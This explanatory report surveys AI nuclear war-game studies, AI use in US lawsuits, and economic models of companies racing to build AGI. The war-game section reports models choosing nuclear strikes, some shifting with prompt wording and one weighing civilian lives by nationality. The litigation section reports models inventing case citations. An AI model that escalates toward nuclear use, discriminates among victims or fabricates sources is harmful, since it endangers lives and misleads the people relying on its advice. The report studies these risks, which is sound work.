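The nuclear policy researchers Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, trace the behaviour to the text that models learn from. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

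An experiment with languages gives this explanation some support. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power that could destroy a defenceless rival without risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93 per cent of runs with English reasoning and 37 per cent with Japanese. The rules were identical, so the model must have picked up different associations from text in the two languages. Its Japanese answers often raised moral concerns about a strike, which the prompt never mentioned.

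Five of the nine models launched in most runs, whatever the language. Adding only an instruction to reason in English raised Claude's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so changing the wording can affect launch rates as much as changing the language.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the design of the games influences whether AI players escalate. They ran three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first, the AI players set their own aims and avoided war, but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

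League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not name the models. Unlike Payne's players, theirs had no assigned goal in the first two versions and could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. Only the goal changed in the third version, so the move format cannot explain why the results changed there, but it could explain part of the difference from Payne's results. League and Dawson therefore propose testing one model in one scenario with all four combinations of assigned or self-chosen goals and menu or free-form moves, which they estimate would take a few hundred runs. If nuclear use appeared only with assigned goals, the earlier studies would have measured the effect of their own instructions. If it appeared in all four combinations, the model would be the more likely cause.

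Even the first result would be only partly reassuring, because a government that consults an AI system in a crisis will tell the system its goals, and could plausibly ask it to "resolve this dispute on our terms."

Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, and its behaviour depended heavily on the set-up. It never chose full nuclear war in Payne's games and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its benchmark answers. In Touchent's runs, however, it launched at least 93 per cent of the time. Touchent's prompt described a leadership that expected to win and a launch that would bring instant victory without risk, and it did not mention victims. The model's training text was the same in all three studies, so it cannot explain the difference.

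The set-up alone cannot explain escalation, because models respond differently to the same set-up. In Touchent's evenly balanced scenario in English, GPT-5.2 launched every time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When each model played against itself under Payne's rules, Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, while GPT-5.2 never used them in 40 turns. The evidence best fits an explanation in which goals and scoring create a reason to escalate and training determines how readily each model acts on it.

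Letting a model decide the results of moves could add to escalation. Matlin lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the ways AI war games can fail. This might have affected Rivera's experiment, where a language model updated the state of the world each day. It cannot explain Payne's results, because his games used fixed formulas to calculate outcomes.

### The role a model plays

The country a model advises can also change its answers. In the benchmark, models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect, raising any model's rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the gap between countries a bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear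 weapons early. A model that recommended the same policy to every country would not reflect the differences between their doctrines.

Payne also gave each leader a personality, and told the models that Beta's leader was unpredictable, dramatic and fond of bravado. When Gemini described its "intuitive and dramatic style" as a tool, it was therefore partly repeating its instructions. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is good reason to think the models really differ, but it does not show how aggressive any of them would have been if both leaders had been described as cautious.

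### Reducing escalation

Instructions might restrain models as well as push them towards war. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this in Rivera's game, in which eight nations choose from 27 actions over 14 days. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

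In one study, lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 per cent, and lowering it to 0.01 cut it by 48 per cent. With the temperature back at 1, adding fifty words of advice from research on escalation to the prompt reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others reduced it by 28 per cent, and asking it to think about ways to de-escalate reduced it by 57 per cent. With that last prompt, the model took no nuclear actions, compared with about six across the ten baseline runs.

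Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results show that a simple change can have a large effect, but the game did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. The experiment also covered only one model and one starting scenario, with ten runs for each change. And if a sentence or two can make a model this much less aggressive, a careless or aggressive user might be able to do the opposite just as easily.

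The temperature result may not hold for other models. A model at low temperature mostly repeats its most likely answer. Mistral's most likely answers were evidently milder than its less likely ones, but a model whose most likely answer is to attack would attack more consistently at a lower temperature.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models used in these experiments. Payne expected this, and wrote that work on larger tournaments and later models had begun. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of his tournament by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.2's successors still change their behavior so sharply under a deadline.

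One informal test suggests that results may not carry over even between models of the same generation from the same developer. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to launch a strike that would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but struck 27 times when they were Chinese. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5, and Fitoussi did not find it in Claude Opus 5.5.

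## How AI is used to win lawsuits

Lawsuits give better evidence about AI as a competitive tool than simulated crises, because the opponents are real and courts keep records of what each side files. Most of that evidence is American. In a US civil case, the claimant files a complaint, and the defendant answers it or asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the case continues, it moves to discovery. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement. Each side usually pays its own lawyers, whoever wins.

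### From the claim to the courtroom

Before filing, a lawyer has to estimate what a claim is worth. Litigation analytics software finds past cases with the same kind of dispute, judge or opposing firm and shows how they ended. In the Daily Journal's *Lawyers embrace litigation analytics but still rely on human judgment* (2026), California lawyers said the software informs their advice but does not replace experience.

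A language model can turn the client's records into a timeline and a first draft of the complaint. Sharon Caffrey of Duane Morris, one of the litigators interviewed for *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (Karp, 2026), gave the example of using AI to find the conflicts in a thousand documents, which would take a paralegal or junior lawyer several weeks. Lawyers also use AI to look for precedents, but checking for invented cases and other mistakes takes up some of the time they save.

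Courts accepted AI in discovery long before chatbots. In 2012 a federal court in New York approved technology-assisted review. Lawyers typically label a sample of documents, and software uses the labels to rank the rest. The lawyers read from the top, then check a random sample of the low-ranked documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed. *Force Multiplier?*, by Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones, contrasts this method with language models, which summarise documents, build chronologies and answer follow-up questions. Courts have no standard test of whether a summary is accurate, so a distorted summary is harder to catch than a badly ranked document.

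AI document-review tools make it harder to overwhelm an opponent with irrelevant documents, because the opponent's software can read them all. But they also give each party less reason to limit the documents it requests.

Lawyers can ask a model to compare a witness's testimony with earlier statements, emails and other witnesses' accounts, and to list the contradictions with page references. During a trial, they can search each day's transcript the same evening. They still have to decide which contradictions matter and how to confront the witness.

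To prepare for a hearing, a lawyer can have a model argue the other side's case or play the judge. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a test in which the model played the advocate instead. In 2025, the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued at the US Supreme Court and had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be "an above-average Supreme Court advocate". However, the justices had asked those questions in response to Unikowsky's answers, so the test could not show how Claude would handle follow-up questions to its own.

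AI is less reliable on long assignments. In October 2026 the testing company Vals AI ran models on a benchmark of complex legal tasks, and the best model fully passed only about a quarter of them, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026). Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for a company that makes rival benchmarks, but that company did not run this test.

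### Insurers against claimants' lawyers

Insurers have used software to value injury claims for about 30 years. The best-known program, Colossus, applies more than 10,000 rules to data such as injury codes and severity ratings, and ignores anything that does not fit into a form. Language models can read the whole claim file, including medical records, police reports and testimony. Insurers can also compare a claim with millions of closed ones, many of which ended in settlements that outsiders never saw.

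Claimants' lawyers now pool their own data. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers, Plaintiff Bar Wage AI Arms Race*, EvenUp has collected settlement figures from more than 2,000 firms. In January 2026 a start-up called Mighty launched an AI agent that negotiates with insurers for injured people. Daniel Ivtsan, who wrote the article, runs AI products at a company that sells services to lawyers, so he has an interest in describing an arms race.

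Ivtsan imagines a case that the claimant's software values at $850,000 and the insurer's at $320,000. If each side trusts its software and would spend $100,000 on a trial, the claimant will accept no less than $750,000 and the insurer will pay no more than $420,000, so they cannot settle. They could settle only if their valuations differed by less than $200,000, their combined cost of a trial. If AI halved that cost, the gap would have to be under $100,000. Better data on both sides should bring the valuations closer, but cheaper trials make any remaining disagreement harder to settle.

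Insurers also settle weak claims, because a $5,000 settlement may cost less than a defence. AI could lead them to refuse to settle more often, since it helps them identify weak claims and fight them cheaply. It could also lead them to pay small sums faster. Ivtsan concedes that there is no published evidence that AI has changed these payments.

### Experiments with AI-assisted legal work

In the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis, some law students had access to GPT-4, a model released in 2023 (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Those students worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most.

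Later tools did better. For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave law students realistic assignments to complete without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers. The tools raised productivity by 50 to 130 per cent in five of the six tasks. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which covered an earlier version of the paper, the trial had 127 participants, and o1-preview improved quality by about 10 to 28 per cent in four tasks, against 8 to 15 per cent for Vincent. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 invented facts or sources, and work done with Vincent contained three.

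Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Both tools date from 2024, so current models would probably do better. The participants were students and had no opponents, so the study measured how well they wrote rather than whether they would have won.

A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota suggests that AI might narrow the gap between weaker and stronger legal writers. When about 100 students used AI to revise a memo, the weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. But all the students used AI for that task, so there was no comparison group. Some students probably did unusually well or badly on their first drafts by chance, and their second drafts would tend to be closer to the average even without AI.

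### Invented citations

A language model can produce a convincing citation to a case that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded the lawyers responsible for fake citations and removed them from the case, although two of them had not known that a colleague had used AI.

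The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI errors in legal filings. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025 and covers only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Well-resourced lawyers have made these errors, as have people representing themselves. Law360's *Legal Tech & AI* reported that a federal judge in Michigan criticised the US government in 2026 for citing "nonexistent case law", apparently because of AI.

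If a lawyer cites a case that an AI invented, the other side can expose it and damage the lawyer's credibility. The other side also loses time searching for a precedent that doesn't exist. Artigliere and colleagues worry more about subtle errors, such as a misleading summary of the evidence, because nobody may notice them before the judge rules.

### When filing becomes cheaper

Suppose a person suing without a lawyer has a 20 per cent chance of winning $30,000, which makes the claim worth $6,000 on average. If preparing the case costs $8,000 in time and fees, the person would lose $2,000 on average by suing, and so drops the claim. If AI cuts that cost to $3,000, the person would gain $3,000 on average, and so files, even though the claim is no stronger.

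Zhang and colleagues model this choice with a third option, hiring a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer would double the chance of winning to 40 per cent and charge $13,000. Without AI, hiring the lawyer is worthwhile for claims above $32,500, and suing alone is never the best choice. With AI, suing alone is worthwhile for claims above $15,000 and better than hiring the lawyer for claims up to $50,000. People with claims between $15,000 and $32,500 now sue when they otherwise would not, while those with claims between $32,500 and $50,000 switch from a lawyer to AI. Both groups increase the number of people suing without lawyers, but only the first increases the number of cases.

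The defendant can use AI too. Suppose a motion would cut the defendant's chance of losing the $30,000 from 20 to 14 per cent if the claimant did not reply. That would save $1,800 on average, so the motion is not worth filing at its old price of $2,000. AI cuts the price to $750, the same proportional cut as the claimant's. The claimant will then spend $450 on a reply, because it raises the chance back to 17 per cent, a gain of $900 on average. The defendant can foresee this and will still file, because even after the reply the motion saves $900 on average, more than the $750 it costs. Together they spend $1,200 to shift an average of $900 from the claimant to the defendant, and the judge has two more documents to read.

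AI also changes what the two sides would settle for before the claimant files. Suppose the rest of the defence costs $4,000 without AI and $1,500 with it. If only the claimant has AI, the defendant expects to lose $10,000 by fighting and the claimant expects to gain $3,000, so they settle at the midpoint of $6,500. If both have AI, the defendant expects to lose $7,350 and the claimant to gain $1,650, so they settle for $4,500. The defendant's AI lowers the settlement by $2,000, but the claimant is still better off than before AI, when the defendant could ignore a threat to sue because suing would have cost the claimant more than it was worth.

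### Lawsuits without lawyers

Federal court records show more cases and more filings per case. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners.

| | Before AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Self-represented cases filed per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
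| Docket entries per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries per case where both sides have lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |

*(Docket entries are the filings, orders and other events a court records, here in a case's first 180 days.)*

Claimants account for the whole increase in litigants without lawyers, since the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall, which suggests that most of the new claimants would otherwise not have sued. The growth is in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. There is almost no growth in patent and securities cases.

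Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that hardship could explain the increase in self-representation just as well as AI. Household debt has grown, people who fall behind on their debts end up in court, and the federal government has cut back the agencies that used to sue on their behalf. Zhang and colleagues compared prisoners' petitions with other civil cases in the same 89 districts. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the other cases, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. This comparison helps rule out causes that affected both groups, but debt and consumer protection matter much more to people outside prison.

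Other evidence counts against hardship as the main cause. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of self-represented claimants whose court fees were waived because they could not afford them fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. An influx of poorer claimants should have raised that share. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that nobody had validated the detector on legal text, but the 800 older complaints are legal text, and it wrongly flagged only one. AI is therefore a likely cause of much of the rise, although none of these studies can show how much.

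Cohen-Sasson compared recent complaints by self-represented claimants, using even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words common in AI writing to identify those that looked AI-written. These had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in the others. Judges still dismissed more of them (61.1 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent), and win rates did not differ significantly. The higher dismissal rate does not show that AI makes a given complaint worse, because easier drafting may bring in weaker claims that people would once have dropped. Many recent cases are also still open, so the final rates could differ.

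Cases have not become faster. In July 2026 most of the lawyers Karp interviewed said that AI had sped up individual tasks but not litigation as a whole. Adam Shartzer, of the law firm Fish & Richardson, said that cases move "on the schedule the court sets", however fast either side works. In Shah and Levy's records, self-represented cases filed since AI spread have been about as likely to end within 180 days as those filed between 2015 and 2019. Judges have kept up so far, but each self-represented case now brings 38 per cent more docket entries, and Congress decides the number of judges.

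### Can an opponent read a litigant's AI conversations?

People who prepare a case with a chatbot often tell it their biggest worries about their position, information their opponents would like to have. US law offers two main protections against disclosure to an opponent. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product rule covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation.

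In February 2026, two federal courts reached different results on whether litigants can keep their work with AI chatbots from the other side. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in New York, the defendant had used Claude on his own initiative to work on his defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied, because Claude is not a lawyer, its maker's privacy policy did not promise confidentiality, and the defence lawyers had not asked for the material. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan, a magistrate judge refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her work with ChatGPT. He treated the material as work product and ChatGPT as a tool, so entering the material into ChatGPT did not count as showing it to an opponent.

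The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, whereas Warner was representing herself. Neither ruling binds other courts. For now, a person who has a lawyer takes a risk by consulting a public chatbot alone, and would be safer if the lawyer directed the work.

### Rich and poor litigants

AI could narrow the gap between litigants because many poor people have no legal help. About three-quarters of civil cases in state courts involve someone without a lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Even mediocre assistance could help them a great deal, and Choi and colleagues' trial suggests that the weakest writers gain most. Cheaper law firms may also catch up, since Zhang and colleagues found that firms with less revenue per lawyer report using AI more thoroughly.

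Shah and Levy used court records to study cases in which people represented themselves and which ended within 180 days. They counted about 390 settlements per quarter before AI and more than 900 by mid-2025. Some of those people presumably received money they would not otherwise have had, but the records do not show how much. Outright wins are still below 1 per cent of outcomes in these cases.

Artigliere and colleagues argue that AI widens the gap between people who use it well and people who don't. Skilled lawyers can use it to test more theories and find weaknesses in an opponent's experts, while unskilled users miss its mistakes. In a survey by Factor, a company that trains lawyers to use AI, more than 80 per cent of legal teams had broad access to AI tools, but less than a third felt very confident using them for legal work (Bloomberg Law, *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI.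 Here’s What We Learned*, 2026). A tenant facing eviction will probably find these tools harder to use than legal professionals do.

Debt collection shows how the gap could widen even if everyone had the same software. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6 per cent of debt cases. When they don't respond, the collector can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a contest. AI helps the collector file more cases but doesn't help a defendant who never replies. Court lawyers spend about four minutes checking each request. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases that collectors had won by default and found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent and awarded less in another 10 per cent.

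Worledge and colleagues then built the court an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and cites the passage it relied on. In an experiment with 66 law students, those using it were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster on the average requirement. The court has not yet shown the same gains in daily work. Still, better tools for the court may help people who never appear there more than a better chatbot would.

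### The Supreme Court

Advocates and judges at the US Supreme Court have adopted AI unevenly. Neal Katyal, who had argued more than 50 cases there, prepared for a case about President Trump's tariffs with a custom AI system trained on 25 years of the justices' questions. He won in February 2026 and later said the system had predicted a way to win over Chief Justice Roberts. Justice Clarence Thomas has said he doesn't even know what generative AI is, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett has said she does not use it because it would be insecure.

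TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) argues that advocates have more freedom to experiment than judges, more money for AI and much more data. A justice may hear 70 cases a year for decades, while most advocates who appear before the Court argue between five and 20 in total. This gives advocates an advantage over the Court but not necessarily over each other, because both sides can study the same public transcripts. In Law360's *Shhh, What AI?*, the scholar Mitu Gulati describes AI as "democratizing" knowledge that only a few insiders used to have. Money would still matter if a custom system predicted the justices' questions much better than an ordinary chatbot, but nobody appears to have tested this.

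Katyal's victory in the tariff case is weak evidence that AI helps win lawsuits. Several elite firms worked on the case, and outside groups filed dozens of briefs. Daniel Epps, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback*, said people found the idea that Katyal's preparation had made the key difference "a little preposterous".

Amr Abouelmagd, a father without a lawyer, used ChatGPT to help write his filings in an international custody dispute with his ex-wife. The case went from a federal court in Brooklyn to the Supreme Court, where Justice Sonia Sotomayor denied an emergency motion in December 2025, giving him a win (Bloomberg Law, *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts*, 2026). ChatGPT helped him take part at a level where lawyers are expensive, but his ex-wife had no lawyer either.

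## Why competing companies may move faster than any of them wants

Companies that develop AI set their own timetables, unlike parties to a lawsuit, and competition may push them to go faster than they would if they could all decide together. The argument has four premises: arriving first brings more benefits than arriving later, speed takes resources away from safety, each company bears only part of the harm it risks, and no company can rely on its rivals to hold back. If all four are true, a company gains by speeding up, no matter what its rivals do. This is the same trap as in the patent example, where both companies bought a tool that left both worse off, but here the potential harm includes a disaster for everyone.

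### The premises and their weak points

An early lead might be valuable for three reasons. Users' questions and corrections help a company improve its product, and a better product attracts more users. A lab can use its best model to write code for the next one. Customers who have built their work around one company's AI agent find it hard to switch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives all three reasons, but it also cites work suggesting that user data matters less when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stops helping. A company that arrives late can also copy what worked and avoid what failed.

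The conflict between speed and safety is clearest in computing power, because a chip that is training a stronger model can't also run safety experiments. But a company can take chips from serving customers instead of from safety research, and some safety work pays for itself, since customers want reliable products. Faster development can be dangerous even when safety research keeps its share of the chips, because the research also takes time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) holds safety research at 5 per cent of each company's computing power. In its main case, faster development is still riskier, because researchers have learned less by the time each level of capability arrives. If they learned nothing from the extra time, slowing down would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous systems.

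Companies neither pay for all the harm they cause nor receive all the benefits they create. Suppose consumers gain C dollars for each dollar of profit, and a disaster would cost society D. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show that a monopolist will release its product exactly when society would want it to if its liability is D/(1 + C). If consumers gain as much as the company does, it should pay for half the harm. A monopolist with less liability releases too readily, and one with more releases too reluctantly.

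In an extreme disaster, the people in charge could also die. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the US atomic bomb project, was prepared to stop it if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. But if billions of other people would die too, someone who fears only for their own life and company still ignores most of the loss, and no court could collect damages afterwards.

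*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the website LessWrong, challenges the last premise. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm a disaster does to each competitor, and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If its rival holds back, a company gets (1 − p)W − pD on average by building and zero by holding back too. Holding back is therefore better once p exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 per cent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is a Stag Hunt, so companies that trust each other can both hold back.

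Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, since the rival creates the danger anyway. Companies may also disagree about how large the risk is. If building is worthwhile only when the risk is below 10 per cent, a company that puts it at 5 per cent will build even if everyone else stops, and that gives the others a reason to start again.

### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

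A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n that it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

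Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With the same µ and e, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes this race more dangerous because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking risks. Knowing more about capabilities also makes it more dangerous because teams learn when taking a risk would help them. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams (how much each minds a rival winning), up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a narrow lead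 takes few precautions.

Extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to skimp on precautions. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent for five teams that know nothing. Companies could reduce the risk similarly by agreeing in advance to share the winnings, since losing would then be less bad for them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to such agreements.

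In this model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they cannot watch their rivals and respond. Only the winner's precautions count in the model, although in reality a dangerous AI that came second could also do harm.

### Does it matter how many companies compete?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on safety lowers the risk of disaster but slows the company down. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, because each company has to worry that a faster rival will reach AGI first. A single company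 would have no such rival.

Once more than a critical number of companies are racing, AGI becomes so dangerous that each company would expect to lose by achieving it, yet they all keep racing. Suppose AGI is worth $20 billion to the winner if it works, a disaster would cost every company $100 billion, and the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. Achieving AGI then has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100, or −$16 billion, and everyone would be better off if nobody tried. But if three companies are racing anyway, a fourth faces the 30 per cent risk whether or not it joins. Its expected value is −$30 billion if it stays out and −$26.5 billion if it joins, because joining gives it a one-in-four chance of winning the prize if AGI works. It should stay out only if its entry would raise the chance of disaster above a third.

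In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda gives the same explanation: a company suffers the catastrophe even if it has left the market, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule for the whole industry would let them slow down without falling behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar zone in a different kind of model and calls it the "suicide region". Companies in that region would have less reason to rush if they were liable for unsafe releases or had to share the prize.

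The effect of limiting computing power also depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. More resources per company always bring AGI closer. Below the critical number, they can still reduce the risk because companies spend part of the extra money on safety, but above it they increase the risk. A limit could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in one with few companies.

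A year earlier, Polborn had reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of companies, using his own model. In it, companies choose how tightly to restrict their AI, and looser restrictions make the AI both stronger and riskier. All the companies release a product, and the least restricted one determines the risk of disaster. Any company with tighter restrictions weakens its own product without making anyone safer, so they all end up with the same restrictions, at a level that depends on the company most eager to win.

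Two competitors are usually the worst case in this model, because in a crowded field a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins. This result assumes that companies fear disaster more than they want to win. If the company most eager to win cares more about winning than about avoiding disaster, the formula implies that adding a third competitor increases the danger. Merging AI companies could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on assumptions that differ between models, such as whether a product that fails to win the market can still cause a disaster.

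### Letting a rival go first

Competition can also make companies too cautious, because each wants another to test the market first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study two companies that can launch an AI product now or later. If a company launches now, everyone learns whether its product is safe, and the company withdraws it if it isn't. If the company waits, it can run private tests, which may miss a fault. The two products rely on similar technology, so a fault in one suggests a fault in the other.

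Suppose that a safe product earns $100 million in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs $400 million in liability. There is a 25 per cent chance that both products are unsafe; otherwise both are safe. Private tests find every fault. Companies that launch together split the profit or the liability equally, but a company that launches early with a safe product keeps 90 per cent of the market when its rival arrives. The expected profits in millions of dollars are:

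| | B waits | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 37.5, B 37.5 | A 7.5, B 42.5 |
| **A launches early** | A 42.5, B 7.5 | A 25, B 25 |

Each company earns more by launching early, whatever the other does, so both launch early and earn less than if both had waited for the test results.

Now suppose that the tests find nothing, the chance that the products are unsafe is 30 per cent, and the early company keeps only 60 per cent of the market. An early launch is the only way to find out whether the products are safe, and it would earn the two companies an expected $20 million in total. But the company that launched would lose $8 million on average, while its rival would gain an average of $28 million by waiting and following only if it was safe. Neither company therefore launches first, and they don't find out whether the products are safe.

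In the full model, companies launch too early when the risk is fairly low and too hesitantly when it is higher. At very high risk neither company launches, as they would also choose if they decided together. Sometimes a company rushes only because it expects its rival to, which Choi, Jeon and Menicucci call a race driven by fear of missing out. These results assume that a company can learn that its product is faulty, withdraw it and limit the damage to one period, which would be impossible if the launch killed everyone.

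### When companies would slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither company's capability is above the threshold. When the leader's capability is above it, both companies face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

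A company races if it develops at full speed whatever its rival does, and paces if it holds capability back so that safety work can keep up. For two companies at the threshold, pacing means developing at speed g.

A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If both race, profits grow at α − β a year, and if both pace, at g(α − β). The simplest version of the model has a constant hazard λ above the threshold. With a discount rate of r, and in multiples of current yearly profit, racing together is worth

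1/(r − (α − β) + λ),

and pacing together is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth more if the yearly hazard, λ, exceeds the yearly growth that both companies give up by pacing, (1 − g)(α − β).

If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and joint racing makes profits grow by 10 per cent a year, the cutoff is 5 per cent a year. With α at 30 per cent, β at 20 per cent and a discount rate of 15 per cent, the model gives:

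| Hazard per year above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 8 per cent, both companies prefer pacing, but they may keep racing because a company loses much more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. A company that drops to half speed loses 15 percentage points of profit growth a year. If its rival also drops to half speed, the company regains 10 points, so its net loss is 5 points, which is less than the hazard it avoids. If the rival keeps racing, the company loses the full 15 points, which is more than the hazard. Slowing down alone also doesn't reduce the hazard unless the company is in the lead, because the more capable company determines the hazard.

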